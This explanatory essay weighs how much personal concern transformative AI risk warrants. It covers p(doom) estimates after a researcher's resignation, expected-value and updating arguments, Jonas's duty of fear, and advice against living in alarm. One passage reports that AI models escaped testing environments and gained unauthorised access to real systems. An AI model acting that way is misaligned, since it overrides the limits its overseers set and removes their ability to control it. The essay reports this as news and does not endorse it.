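# How much to care about transformative AI: the arguments for and against intense personal concern

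## What it means to care about transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some of the people who build AI expect it within a few years, and some think it could kill everyone. This raises the question of how much someone who takes the prospect seriously should let it affect their feelings, attention and plans. Some people have rearranged their lives around it. Others think that nobody is obliged to care that much, that living in alarm does harm, or that the alarm rests on an inaccurate description of the technology.

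For years the claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated mainly among AI researchers and on effective-altruist forums, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. It reached the general public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end ...", a line that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes from the post. The Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, put the reach at more than 100 million people overnight. (Axios gives a similar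 figure as views, which is a safer description, since one person can account for several.)

The line about the end of the decade is Coxon's account of what his colleagues think possible, and it gives no probability. Three days later he gave his own estimate, for a longer period. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports that he sees a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. TMZ, a celebrity-news site, paraphrases him here, so the exact wording of the condition is uncertain. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction," according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

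Former colleagues then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend. In a post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

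Coxon had also left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, though Axios notes that he still holds equity in OpenAI. His resignation is therefore hard to read as an attempt to promote Anthropic. Giving up the stock is some evidence that he is sincere, though it does little to show that he is right.

The size of a warning's audience is not evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg calls two resignation posts nearly identical, but Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million. Lichtenberg borrows an explanation from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In what they call an "availability cascade", people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, whatever the evidence for it, so a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one.

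### What a p(doom) is a probability of

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's p(doom) is the probability they put on AI causing one. If everybody survives but machines permanently control the world, that still counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone's p(doom) can therefore be much higher than their probability of extinction. The figures from Coxon and Hubinger are both about extinction.

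An estimate's time frame matters as much. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explains p(doom) as the estimated chance that advanced AI "ultimately" causes a catastrophe that threatens human survival, which sets no deadline. Coxon's 10% covers ten years. If, for illustration, the danger were the same in each of those years, the yearly risk would be a little over 1%, and the risk up to the end of 2030 would be between 4% and 5%. A reader who merges the viral sentence with the later figure and comes away with "10% by 2030" has more than doubled the estimate.

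Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but he declined to give a probability of disaster. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he objects that a single percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and could be even higher than 10% on the wrong one. His objection has merit, even though he could weigh the two paths and give an overall figure. That figure would hide the part of the risk that people can still change, which bears directly on whether anyone's concern is worth having.

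A more basic complaint is that nobody can check these numbers. *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Harford (2026), contrasts them with the forecasts of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock ties each forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. This method works poorly for forecasts of human extinction. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Other forecasts are far lower. For example, AI forecasters in a project Tetlock has joined put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at under 0.5%. A p(doom) is best read as a summary of one person's judgement, and it needs a date and a condition before it can be compared with anyone else's.

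### Why the prospect no longer looks remote

For many people, events in 2026 made the subject less speculative. Huamani recounts that in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg lists Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. In August Anthropic's own risk assessment still rated catastrophic harm from automated AI research as a low risk, but the company said it had become "less confident in this assessment", according to IBTimes Australia. Hubinger also rated current models a low risk, but said he worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable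 than people) arising once AI systems improve their own successors, a process he said was going faster than Anthropic had thought. None of this makes extinction likely, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was marketing before the two companies sell shares to the public. Still, a person who worries about AI in late 2026 can point to actual incidents and named insiders, and doesn't have to rely on arguments about hypothetical future machines.

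### Four things that caring covers

Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone is supposed to do. She wrote that posts like his leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Her complaint covers two different problems, anxiety and the lack of a plan, and a person could solve either one and still have the other.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025), an essay for people who expect the worst, separates four questions: what to believe, what to do, where to put one's attention, and what to feel. Ruby puts the chance of things going well at perhaps 3% or 5%, and admits to being unsure, but the questions are just as useful to someone who puts the chance of doom at 1%.

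Belief covers the probability, the date and how firmly a person holds either. Doing covers work, money, votes and family plans. Attention often doesn't follow belief, Ruby observes, but people tend to assume it does, so it is easy to overlook. Someone can be convinced that disaster is coming and avoid thinking about it, and Ruby asks whether that person is any better off than one who never believed it. Ruby thinks people should spend some but not all of their time thinking about the danger, and that nearly everybody spends too little. Feeling covers any mixture of fear, grief, anger and hope, including very little of any of them.

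Marta, a hypothetical secondary school chemistry teacher, reads Hubinger's post in September and comes to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036. She reads about AI for two hours every night, with the mild interest of someone following a foreign election, but she sleeps well and changes nothing else in her life. In January she joins a campaign for AI regulation, gives it one evening a week, and stops reading the news. She is now doing more about AI but paying less attention to it, and she has started waking at four in the morning with dread. In June a friend who knows the field persuades her to lower her estimate to 1%, but the dread remains.

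Whether Marta cares about AI depends on whether caring means belief, attention, feeling or action. In September she had the belief and the attention, but she took no action and felt very little. By June she had the feeling and was taking action, but had lost most of the belief. At no point did she show what could be called intense concern, in which AI takes up a large share of a person's feelings, attention and major decisions as well as their beliefs. Advice to "care more" or "care less" would be useless to her unless the adviser said which of the four they meant.

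The four affect one another. Ruby remarks that people who are depressed predict worse outcomes, and that they can mistake the strength of an emotion for evidence that the belief behind it is true. For many people, two hours of reading a night would produce Marta's dread much sooner than January. Ruby also holds that one may change a painful feeling by making one's beliefs truer or by changing the world, but not by adopting a more comfortable belief or filling one's attention with distractions. Many people would reject the rule about distraction, since it may be sensible to look away from a danger one can't affect.

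### When a feeling fits and when it helps

People who argue about fear of AI often shift between two standards for judging an emotion, whether it is based on true beliefs and whether it is useful. In an example from one of Ruby's footnotes, your lunch has vanished from the office fridge for the third time and you are angry with a colleague. You might be wrong about who took it, in which case your anger is based on a mistake. Or you might be right, but the colleague is 80 and has dementia, so anger will achieve nothing and it makes more sense to get him to retire.

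Philosophers would say that the anger in the mistaken case isn't fitting. A fitting emotion represents its object correctly, as fear does when the thing feared is dangerous. In the other case the anger is useless, which is a separate failing. The dementia complicates the example slightly, since one could argue that anger doesn't fit a man who can't help what he does. A clearer case is a patient waiting from Monday to Friday for a biopsy result. Her fear fits all week, because she may be seriously ill, but it keeps her awake for four nights and has no effect on the result. An emotion can also be useful without being fitting. A father with an exaggerated fear of a quiet road may keep his toddler safer than a father who judges the traffic accurately.

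One way to confuse such standards is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named this error in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000). Envy may be a vice, but it still fits when a rival has something good that the envious person lacks. Fit also differs from usefulness. The patient's lost sleep gives her a pragmatic reason to be less afraid, one based on the effects of the fear, but it doesn't show that she is safe.

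So whether the danger from AI is real is a separate question from whether worrying about it does you any good, and proof of the danger would not by itself show that anyone ought to be frightened. Much of the public argument confuses these two questions. According to TMZ, the commentator Scott Galloway accused people sounding the alarm of "catastrophizing", and Coxon granted that it was a fair call-out. The word can mean that a fear is larger than the danger, or it can mean a habit of mind that hurts the person who has it. Evidence about AI can help assess the first charge, but the second requires evidence about people, such as what therapists report from their anxious clients.

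Whether an emotion fits its object also depends on how strong it is. Mild unease would be too weak for a grizzly bear at arm's length, and terror is usually too strong for a wasp. It is much less obvious how much fear fits a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years, and people who agree on that probability can disagree about the answer.

### How many people are concerned

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said p(doom) had become a "gut-level question" for millions of ordinary people. View counts can't establish that, and the best survey figures predate Coxon's post. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of US adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults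 from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

Almost all of the rise since 2021 in the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI came between December 2022, when it was 38%, and the summer of 2023, when it reached 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026), but the change hardly matters, because the current wording produced almost the same figure a year later. Among adults under 30, the share has kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

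These figures show whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, but not how strongly they feel. Someone mildly annoyed by a bank's chatbot is counted in the same 52% as someone who lies awake worrying about AI. Pew's question also didn't mention extinction. Jobs may explain much of the concern, since 71% of the same respondents expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. And a person who thinks AI may either cure most diseases or kill everyone could honestly answer "equally concerned and excited", and so wouldn't be counted in the concerned majority despite being one of the most frightened people in the country.

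### Four positions

People who have considered how much an individual should care about transformative AI hold four main positions. The first is that the stakes warrant intense concern. On this view, someone who claims to believe that AI may soon end humanity's future or take it out of human control, but whose feelings, attention and major decisions haven't changed, has not properly taken in that belief. The second is that a person should act on the risk without living in alarm, because the work needs doing and dread doesn't help. The third is that people's picture of the technology is distorted by high-stakes framing, the habit of presenting AI as something on which humanity's survival or whole future will soon depend. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards this framing as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. The fourth is that a person may put ordinary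 life first, giving most of their care to their family, friends and work, even if the danger is real.

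## The case that the stakes warrant intense concern

Someone may sincerely put the chance of human extinction at 10% and still give it less thought than renovating a kitchen. Defenders of intense concern think that such a person's belief is often reasonable, and that the person feels too little concern given that belief. Their four main arguments don't all support the same conclusion. Someone could accept Nate Soares's argument about large numbers and conclude only that they should act differently, whereas Hans Jonas thought people had a duty to be afraid.

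### Feelings that stop growing with the numbers

Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay *On Caring* in 2014. He observes that being told the star Sirius is as big as a million Earths feels almost the same as being told it is as big as a billion. This is scope insensitivity, the tendency of feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of things or people affected. Soares guesses that his own capacity for caring suits a circle of about 150 people. Saving the whole world would feel about as wonderful as saving one life, though it would matter billions of times more.

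He therefore thinks people should do the multiplication and trust the result over their feelings. Daniel, a student in the essay, imagines finding an oil-soaked bird on a beach after the Deepwater Horizon spill and decides he would give three minutes or $3 to have it cleaned. When he multiplies this by the many thousands of oiled birds, he finds to his horror that his concern for them is worth two months' hard work or $50,000, enough to clean about 17,000 birds at $3 each.

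The method in *On Caring* applies easily to AI, though the essay doesn't argue that AI is dangerous. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives. At 1%, it is 80 million. Hardly anyone could feel the difference between those figures. On Soares's reasoning, then, Marta, the chemistry teacher, can't judge how much is at stake from the mild interest with which she first read about AI.

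Soares himself describes an awkward result of the multiplication. Once Daniel has also counted hunger, war, neglected children and the future of civilisation, the total far exceeds all the time and money he has. He ends up giving the birds far less than $50,000, because even $3 could do more good elsewhere. So he can use the method to conclude that AI matters more than oiled birds, but not to decide how much of his life to devote to it, since for every large problem the answer is more than he has. To rank the problems by where to spend his time, he would also need to know what his time would change, which he can't work out from the size of a problem.

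Some people reject the starting point. *On ‘On Caring’*, a friendly reply to Soares, disclaims many of the intuitions behind his essay but offers no rebuttal, because deep-seated values are hard to change. Someone who denies that 800 million deaths are ten times as bad as 80 million will find the multiplication unpersuasive. But that view is difficult to hold about real people, since few of us would say that the second half of a town matters less because the first half has already drowned.

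Soares's recommendation is also less emotional than his title suggests. He compares caring to courage, which means doing the right thing while afraid. Nobody can feel the appropriate amount about problems this large, he says, and the most admired altruists don't feel more than other people; they have learned not to rely on the feeling. He doubts that guilt motivates anyone for long, though he does recommend a certain desperation, which comes from seeing how many problems would deserve a lifetime's work. His argument gives people reason to consider AI in their major decisions, but little reason to try to feel worse. Someone in despair about AI could fairly conclude from it that despair is no better a measure of the stakes than calm.

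### Worry that a person can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focuses more on how people feel about the risk. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) he recalls laughing when he first heard about the danger, at a picnic in 2013, and asking whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. The arguments later persuaded him, but he still wasn't viscerally worried. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but when he asked someone at the institute how to picture an AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives".

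For some years he took his lack of gut-level alarm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong, and he still thinks it can be one. But he began to notice that he was surprised, at a gut level, by things he had already predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was shocked when he first used one of the newer ones. He quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Gut feelings are also unreliable about death. Everyone knows they will die, but many people take it in only when a doctor shows them a scan, so a gut feeling that you won't die is poor evidence that you won't.

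If people can tell now that the sight of much more powerful AI would alarm them, Carlsmith argues, they should be more worried already. Behind this lies a rule of probability. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold once the evidence is in, with each one weighted by how likely you think you are to end up there. Suppose you see an even chance that in 2030 you will put the risk of extinction at 30%, because AI has become powerful and hard to control, and an even chance that you will put it at 2%. Then your figure today should be:

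0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

If you say 5% instead, your beliefs don't fit together, and Carlsmith shows with a bet how that could cost you money. Imagine someone who thinks, from a comfortable distance, that doom would be 20% likely if GPT-6 (a hypothetical future model when he wrote) turned out to be "scary smart". They agree that in that case they will sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. That looks like a good deal, as they expect to value the ticket at $20. Then the model arrives, their gut wakes up, and they put doom at 50%. Now they have to sell for $30 a ticket that they think is worth $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting.)

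You can follow the rule and still sometimes predict which way your mind will probably change. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you think GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being scary smart. You would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so your estimate today should be 42%. There is an 80% chance that your estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the average expected change is zero.

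Even someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine can therefore expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from Grace. You are drifting down a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile along will say so. When you pass that spot and see no sign, your chance of dying rises to 10%. If your estimate jumped to 50% instead, either you learned something unexpected or you didn't believe your original numbers. Similarly, people who think powerful AI is likely, but only slightly likely to kill everyone, should grow more worried as it approaches, but only by a little.

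The rule also limits how likely you can consider a large increase in your estimate. You should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise the average of your possible future estimates would exceed today's figure, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case. Carlsmith thinks he got this wrong himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that dangerous AI systems able to out-think humanity would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that he would put the danger at about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

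Anyone whose estimate rose from 1% to 10% over the summer of 2026 can run the same check by asking whether, in the spring, they would have called such a summer less than 10% likely. If not, either the old estimate was too low or the new one partly reflects shock.

The rule covers only the changes of mind that you expect evidence to produce, so a change caused by shock falls outside it. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a flying phobia who knows that once she is on the plane, she will think a crash much more likely. Her phobia will cause that change, not anything she learns about the plane, so she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. The rule also works poorly for numbers that people produce under pressure. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and a second later one in 10^40, and it would be silly to accuse them of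 having ignored overwhelming evidence.

Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether your fear on meeting a very powerful AI would be more like learning or more like a phobia. He mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he would count it as good news if that future self were not scared. People who know they panic easily have less reason to defer to their future selves.

Even where the rule holds, it applies to probabilities and not to feelings. If a patient waiting for a biopsy result expects bad news with a probability of 20%, she should believe there is a 20% chance she is seriously ill. It doesn't follow that on Monday she should feel a fifth of the terror she would feel if the news on Friday were bad. Carlsmith's argument is strong against people who dismiss the danger because it doesn't feel real, but it is a much weaker reason to feel afraid in advance. He says himself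 that making the horror vivid isn't always productive.

### The risk to oneself

Many people who worry about AI are longtermists, who think that the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, complains that this makes the danger sound remote and philosophical. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The pseudonymous author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, estimated his own chance of dying in the next 30 years. Using actuarial tables, he put the risk from ordinary causes at 5.3%. For AI, he got 3.7% by multiplying a published forecast of when artificial general intelligence would arrive by Carlsmith's estimate of a 7.9% chance that its arrival would lead to an existential catastrophe.

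So if he did die within 30 years, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause (3.7 out of a total of 9). He estimated that no single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of the other deaths, which would make AI the most likely single cause of his death.

The figure is too high for at least two reasons. A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that the spreadsheet lets AI kill people who have already died of something else, though correcting this changes the answer only a little. The larger problem is that Carlsmith's 7.9% also covers futures in which machines take control but leave people alive, and those add nothing to anyone's chance of dying young. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist also grants that the inputs may be biased well upwards, since nearly everyone who had seriously estimated them was already worried. (His personal guesses were higher still.)

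It is easy to redo the sum with other probabilities. Let p be the chance that AI kills you within T years, and assume that the danger is the same in every year. The yearly risk is then:

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

A 30-year-old American's ordinary risk of dying before age 31 is 0.127%, or about one in 790, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026).

| Chance that AI kills you within 20 years | Yearly risk | Multiple of a 30-year-old's ordinary yearly risk |
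| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| 2.5% | 0.127% | 1 |
| 4.35% | 0.22% | 1.75 |
| 10% | 0.53% | 4.1 |

If a 30-year-old had a 2.5% chance of being killed by AI over the next 20 years, spread evenly, AI would be as dangerous to them this year as all other causes of death combined. The break-even point is about 1.5% for women and 3.5% for men, because young men die at a higher rate. But ordinary risk grows with age. In the life table from Arias and colleagues, 98,027 of every 100,000 people live to 30 and 93,763 live to 50, so 4.35% of 30-year-olds die in the next 20 years. The risk from AI would have to be at least 4.35% to match all other causes over the whole period.

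These risks are large for a young person but fairly normal for someone in middle age. If a 30-year-old accepts the 10% figure over 20 years, her chance of dying this year, with ordinary risks included, is about that of an average 57-year-old. If she agrees with Coxon and Hubinger that the 10% applies to the next ten years, it is about that of a 64-year-old. People of 64 take precautions and make wills, but few of them let the prospect of death dominate their lives, and few people think they should. Unlike an ordinary death, extinction would kill a person's children too, which is a good reason to find it more frightening, although that reason goes beyond self-interest.

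Nostalgebraist gave more weight to the objection that the 41% shouldn't motivate anyone. If you die young, a bus is much more likely to kill you than Alzheimer's disease, but that isn't a reason to care more about buses and less about Alzheimer's. The share of early deaths due to AI would be the right measure only if you placed no value on your life after 2052.

A better measure is how much life you stand to lose. At 2024 death rates, a 10% chance of death spread over the next 20 years reduces a 30-year-old's life expectancy by about four years, and a 1% chance reduces it by about five months. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought such estimates understate the loss, since a person who survives the arrival of advanced AI might be able to live as long as they like. His argument depends on a very optimistic view of what happens if things go well.

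AISafetyIsNotLongtermist agreed that self-interest alone wouldn't justify working on AI safety, because one person can do so little about the danger. He compared the situation to climate change. He meant the statistic to be "emotionally visceral", so that people would feel something he thought obvious from the published estimates. The calculation shows that a person can care about AI for ordinary reasons, without any unusual philosophy, but not that caring would do them any good.

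Other effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good) have set the bar lower. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* proposes that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within one's lifetime is enough to support most of the movement's main conclusions about AI. For a 30-year-old with 50 years left, that comes to 0.02% a year, about a sixth of her current risk of dying from ordinary causes. If 1% is enough, that is because 8 billion other people face the same risk. *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism* distinguishes caring about extinction from ranking it above every other cause. Measured by near-term results, campaigns against factory farming look much more cost-effective, so putting AI first probably requires giving the far future a lot of weight.

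### Fear as a duty

Soares observed that feelings can't keep up with large numbers and advised people to act without relying on them. Günther Anders, a German philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, noticed a similar problem but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought people had become able to make things whose effects they couldn't imagine. A few people could kill hundreds of thousands with one bomb, but nobody could picture or mourn that many dead. Anders considered this a moral emergency, because people who can't imagine what they are doing have nothing to hold them back. He thought they had to stretch their imaginations until they could be frightened. In *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), he called for the courage to be afraid. He wanted a fear that would send people into the streets rather than into shelters, and he wanted them to feel it on behalf of future generations.

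Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), a book about what modern technology might do to nature and later generations. He asked people to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", as quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004). To find out what that required, he proposed a "heuristics of fear", which uses fear as a method of discovery. People often don't notice that they value something until they see it under threat. By imagining the loss of humanity, they can learn what they most want to protect while there is still time.

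Jonas thought this gave people a duty to work at imagining the distant effects of their technology, and then a duty to let what they imagined move them. He knew that people fear their own violent death without effort but have to cultivate fear for those not yet born. He also held that when forecasts conflict and humanity's existence is at stake, the gloomy forecast should carry more weight, since no one has the right to gamble with everybody's future.

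Fear might be called for because it fits a real danger, because it is useful, or because a good person would feel it. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that the duty to feel fear that Jonas proposes can't be reduced to any of these. If that is right, proof that fear is useless wouldn't refute Jonas, and Marta's dread wouldn't satisfy him unless it was fear for the right people.

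People can't become afraid by deciding to, but they can decide what to read and imagine, and whether to stay with a thought or drop it. The demand to be afraid is reasonable if it is treated as a duty to pay attention. Someone who builds or promotes a technology that might end humanity, and never tries to imagine that happening, has neglected that duty.

Preferring the gloomy forecast is harder to defend. Nearly every path has one, including giving up AI, since people might then fail to stop a pandemic that AI could have helped with. Anyone choosing between two gloomy forecasts still has to ask how likely each one is. Making fear a duty could also tempt leaders to frighten people for their own good. Critics have called Jonas an authoritarian because he was willing to consider tyranny and a "noble lie" as ways of averting ecological disaster. His defenders reply that he raised these possibilities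 to warn people to change course voluntarily before someone forced them to.

### When the gut comes to believe it

Soon after Carlsmith published his essay, a student who ran a university effective-altruism group wrote *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. He recounts that about six months earlier he had grasped, viscerally, that he was going to die. In the same period, he came to feel in his gut what he already believed about AI. He became depressed and lost much of his motivation to work. He put off his exams, expected a lower mark in his degree, and ran his group badly. The change was supposed to bring his altruism into line with the stakes, but he came to care less about helping others and more about saving himself.

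He also saw some benefits, having examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and, he thought, somewhat improved his opinions on AI safety. But he considered the improvement small and thought it did not outweigh the harm, even judged purely by the good he could do for others. In the comments he went further, saying that intuiting these beliefs had on balance made him worse at forming true ones. This counts against Carlsmith's main reason for taking gut-level alarm seriously, which is that it may improve a person's judgement.

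This is one person's account, and he is careful not to overstate what it shows. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time, and because his fears of death and AI began together, he can't say which one harmed him. Another commenter knew of others who had been badly harmed by absorbing pessimistic beliefs about AI, but that is also an anecdote, and surveys are a better guide to how often this happens.

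Carlsmith replied that how to handle these feelings well is a separate question from what a person can learn from them about the world, and that both deserve attention. His essay had already said that the right approach varies from person to person and that staying motivated and free of depression is a separate skill. This concession means that a person can accept his whole argument about probabilities, raise their estimate of the danger, and still have a good reason not to dwell on it.

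The student meant his advice for people like himself, who can act on a belief without feeling it. He had always been good at that, so he had little to gain from the feeling, but someone who has believed in the danger for years and done nothing about it might gain more.

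## The case for acting on the risk without living in alarm

The student who warned against believing things on a gut level could act on the danger from AI before he felt it, and he worked worse after he began to feel it. Some people who take the danger at least as seriously think his earlier state is better. They accept that the stakes are enormous and that people should act, but they don't think this calls for years of fear.

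### How much anxiety is the right amount

In June 2026, Luisa Rodriguez asked Spencer Greenberg how much anxiety would be right if worry had to match the size of the problem. They were speaking on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Rodriguez said that many of her everyday worries get more attention than they deserve, but that threats to all of humanity probably deserve more worry than people give them. Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, which makes self-improvement tools, and has co-written a book on psychological techniques. His team had surveyed people who work on such problems, but his answer rests mostly on reasoning about the effects of fear.

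He began with a standard exercise that he thinks fails here. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, a therapist may ask a client to weigh the evidence for and against a worrying thought. For example, a woman who fears that a friend no longer likes her because the friend hasn't texted back sees that the thought is probably false and feels better. The exercise works when the fear exaggerates the danger. Someone who has spent years reading about AI has usually weighed the evidence already and still finds the danger real, so weighing it again won't help. It wouldn't help Marta, the chemistry teacher, much either, because a friend has already persuaded her to lower her estimate from 10% to 1% and she still wakes at four in the morning.

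Greenberg argues that hypervigilance, the state of being constantly on guard, suits a danger that arrives suddenly and is soon over, because it prepares a person to take drastic action. If it continues, it harms the body and mind, and can disturb digestion. The danger from AI may last for years. Greenberg compares someone facing it to an athlete training for the Olympics. Even one who cares only about winning doesn't push her body to the limit every day, because she would get injured or burn out and lose to a rival who rested.

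So even people who cared only about preventing extinction would have a reason not to live in alarm. Defenders of intense concern therefore can't easily dismiss the argument as self-indulgence. But the argument depends on facts about people. Coaches can use decades of results to judge how much rest an athlete needs, while nobody has such a record for people trying to prevent a catastrophe. Greenberg also concedes that many high achievers drive themselves with harsh self-criticism and that it often works, though it does them serious psychological harm. Experiments on fear and action are a better test of his claim than the comparison with athletes.

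Rodriguez was still drawn to the idea that constant fear was "proportionate to the truth", and she suspected that fear and guilt made her work harder. Greenberg then borrowed a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, and asked where she would set a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. Burns had found that patients sometimes resist treatment because they think the therapist wants to reduce a feeling to zero, which seems wrong to them. Rodriguez said at once that she would turn her fear far down, though not to zero.

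The same reasoning applies to following the news. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. Before each trip, the friend checks the weather reports repeatedly and cancels if the forecast is doubtful. After each safe landing, he concludes that flying is safe if you check constantly, so he stays afraid. Rodriguez pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because flying really is safe. But reading every story about AI doesn't make readers any safer, and Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the story only reminds them of a danger they already knew about. He suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, which is easier for a teacher than for someone who works in AI policy.

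### What sort of emergency it is

People who put their normal lives on hold often say that AI is an emergency. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, examined this in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). People can get more done now by skipping sleep, neglecting the house or running up debt, but they have to make up for it later. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much time they have. Staying up all night may make sense if you have five hours to deal with something, but if you have a year, you will get more done by sleeping normally.

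Whether such sacrifices make sense also depends on how well you know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what they need to do, and may reasonably work long hours at a mind-numbing job to earn the money. Salamon thinks nobody knows what to do about AI that precisely, so she argues that general resources such as knowledge, friendships, health and practice at finishing projects are more likely to prove useful than whatever a person would get by sacrificing them. She has seen people exhaust themselves on more or less random machine learning internships because they thought AI risk made it necessary.

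Her second consideration matters more because it doesn't depend on a forecast. She would not be surprised if the most dangerous period were a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Someone who is sure it is two years away could answer her point about time by saying that two years is short enough to sprint, although few people can go without proper sleep for more than a few days. The second consideration would still apply, because a short deadline doesn't make it clearer which work will help.

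Salamon acknowledges that an emergency can improve a life. People who nearly die sometimes drop habits and obligations that never mattered to them. She suggests telling this kind of awakening from a false emergency by what happens to a person's long-term abilities. People woken up by the thought of AI tend to exercise, see friends and try new things, while people in a false emergency live on stimulants and have no time to read a textbook.

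Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, so she has good reason to want people to take the risk seriously. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024), she says a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify a pause. She also admits that thinking about AI every day makes it easy to grow more frightened and more convinced that doom is near and almost certain.

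In an essay against freaking out about the risk, Elmore describes an impulse to keep the urgency in mind at all times, as though refusing to live normally were a way of fighting the threat. She thinks this impulse makes people less useful. Some volunteers lose patience with protests, which take years of cooperation to grow, and would rather post a video and hope it goes viral. They accuse her of not taking AI seriously because she plans three to six years ahead. Others keep saying that they only have to keep going for three years, because by then they will have won or be dead, and a few are so exhausted that they begin to see an advantage in dying.

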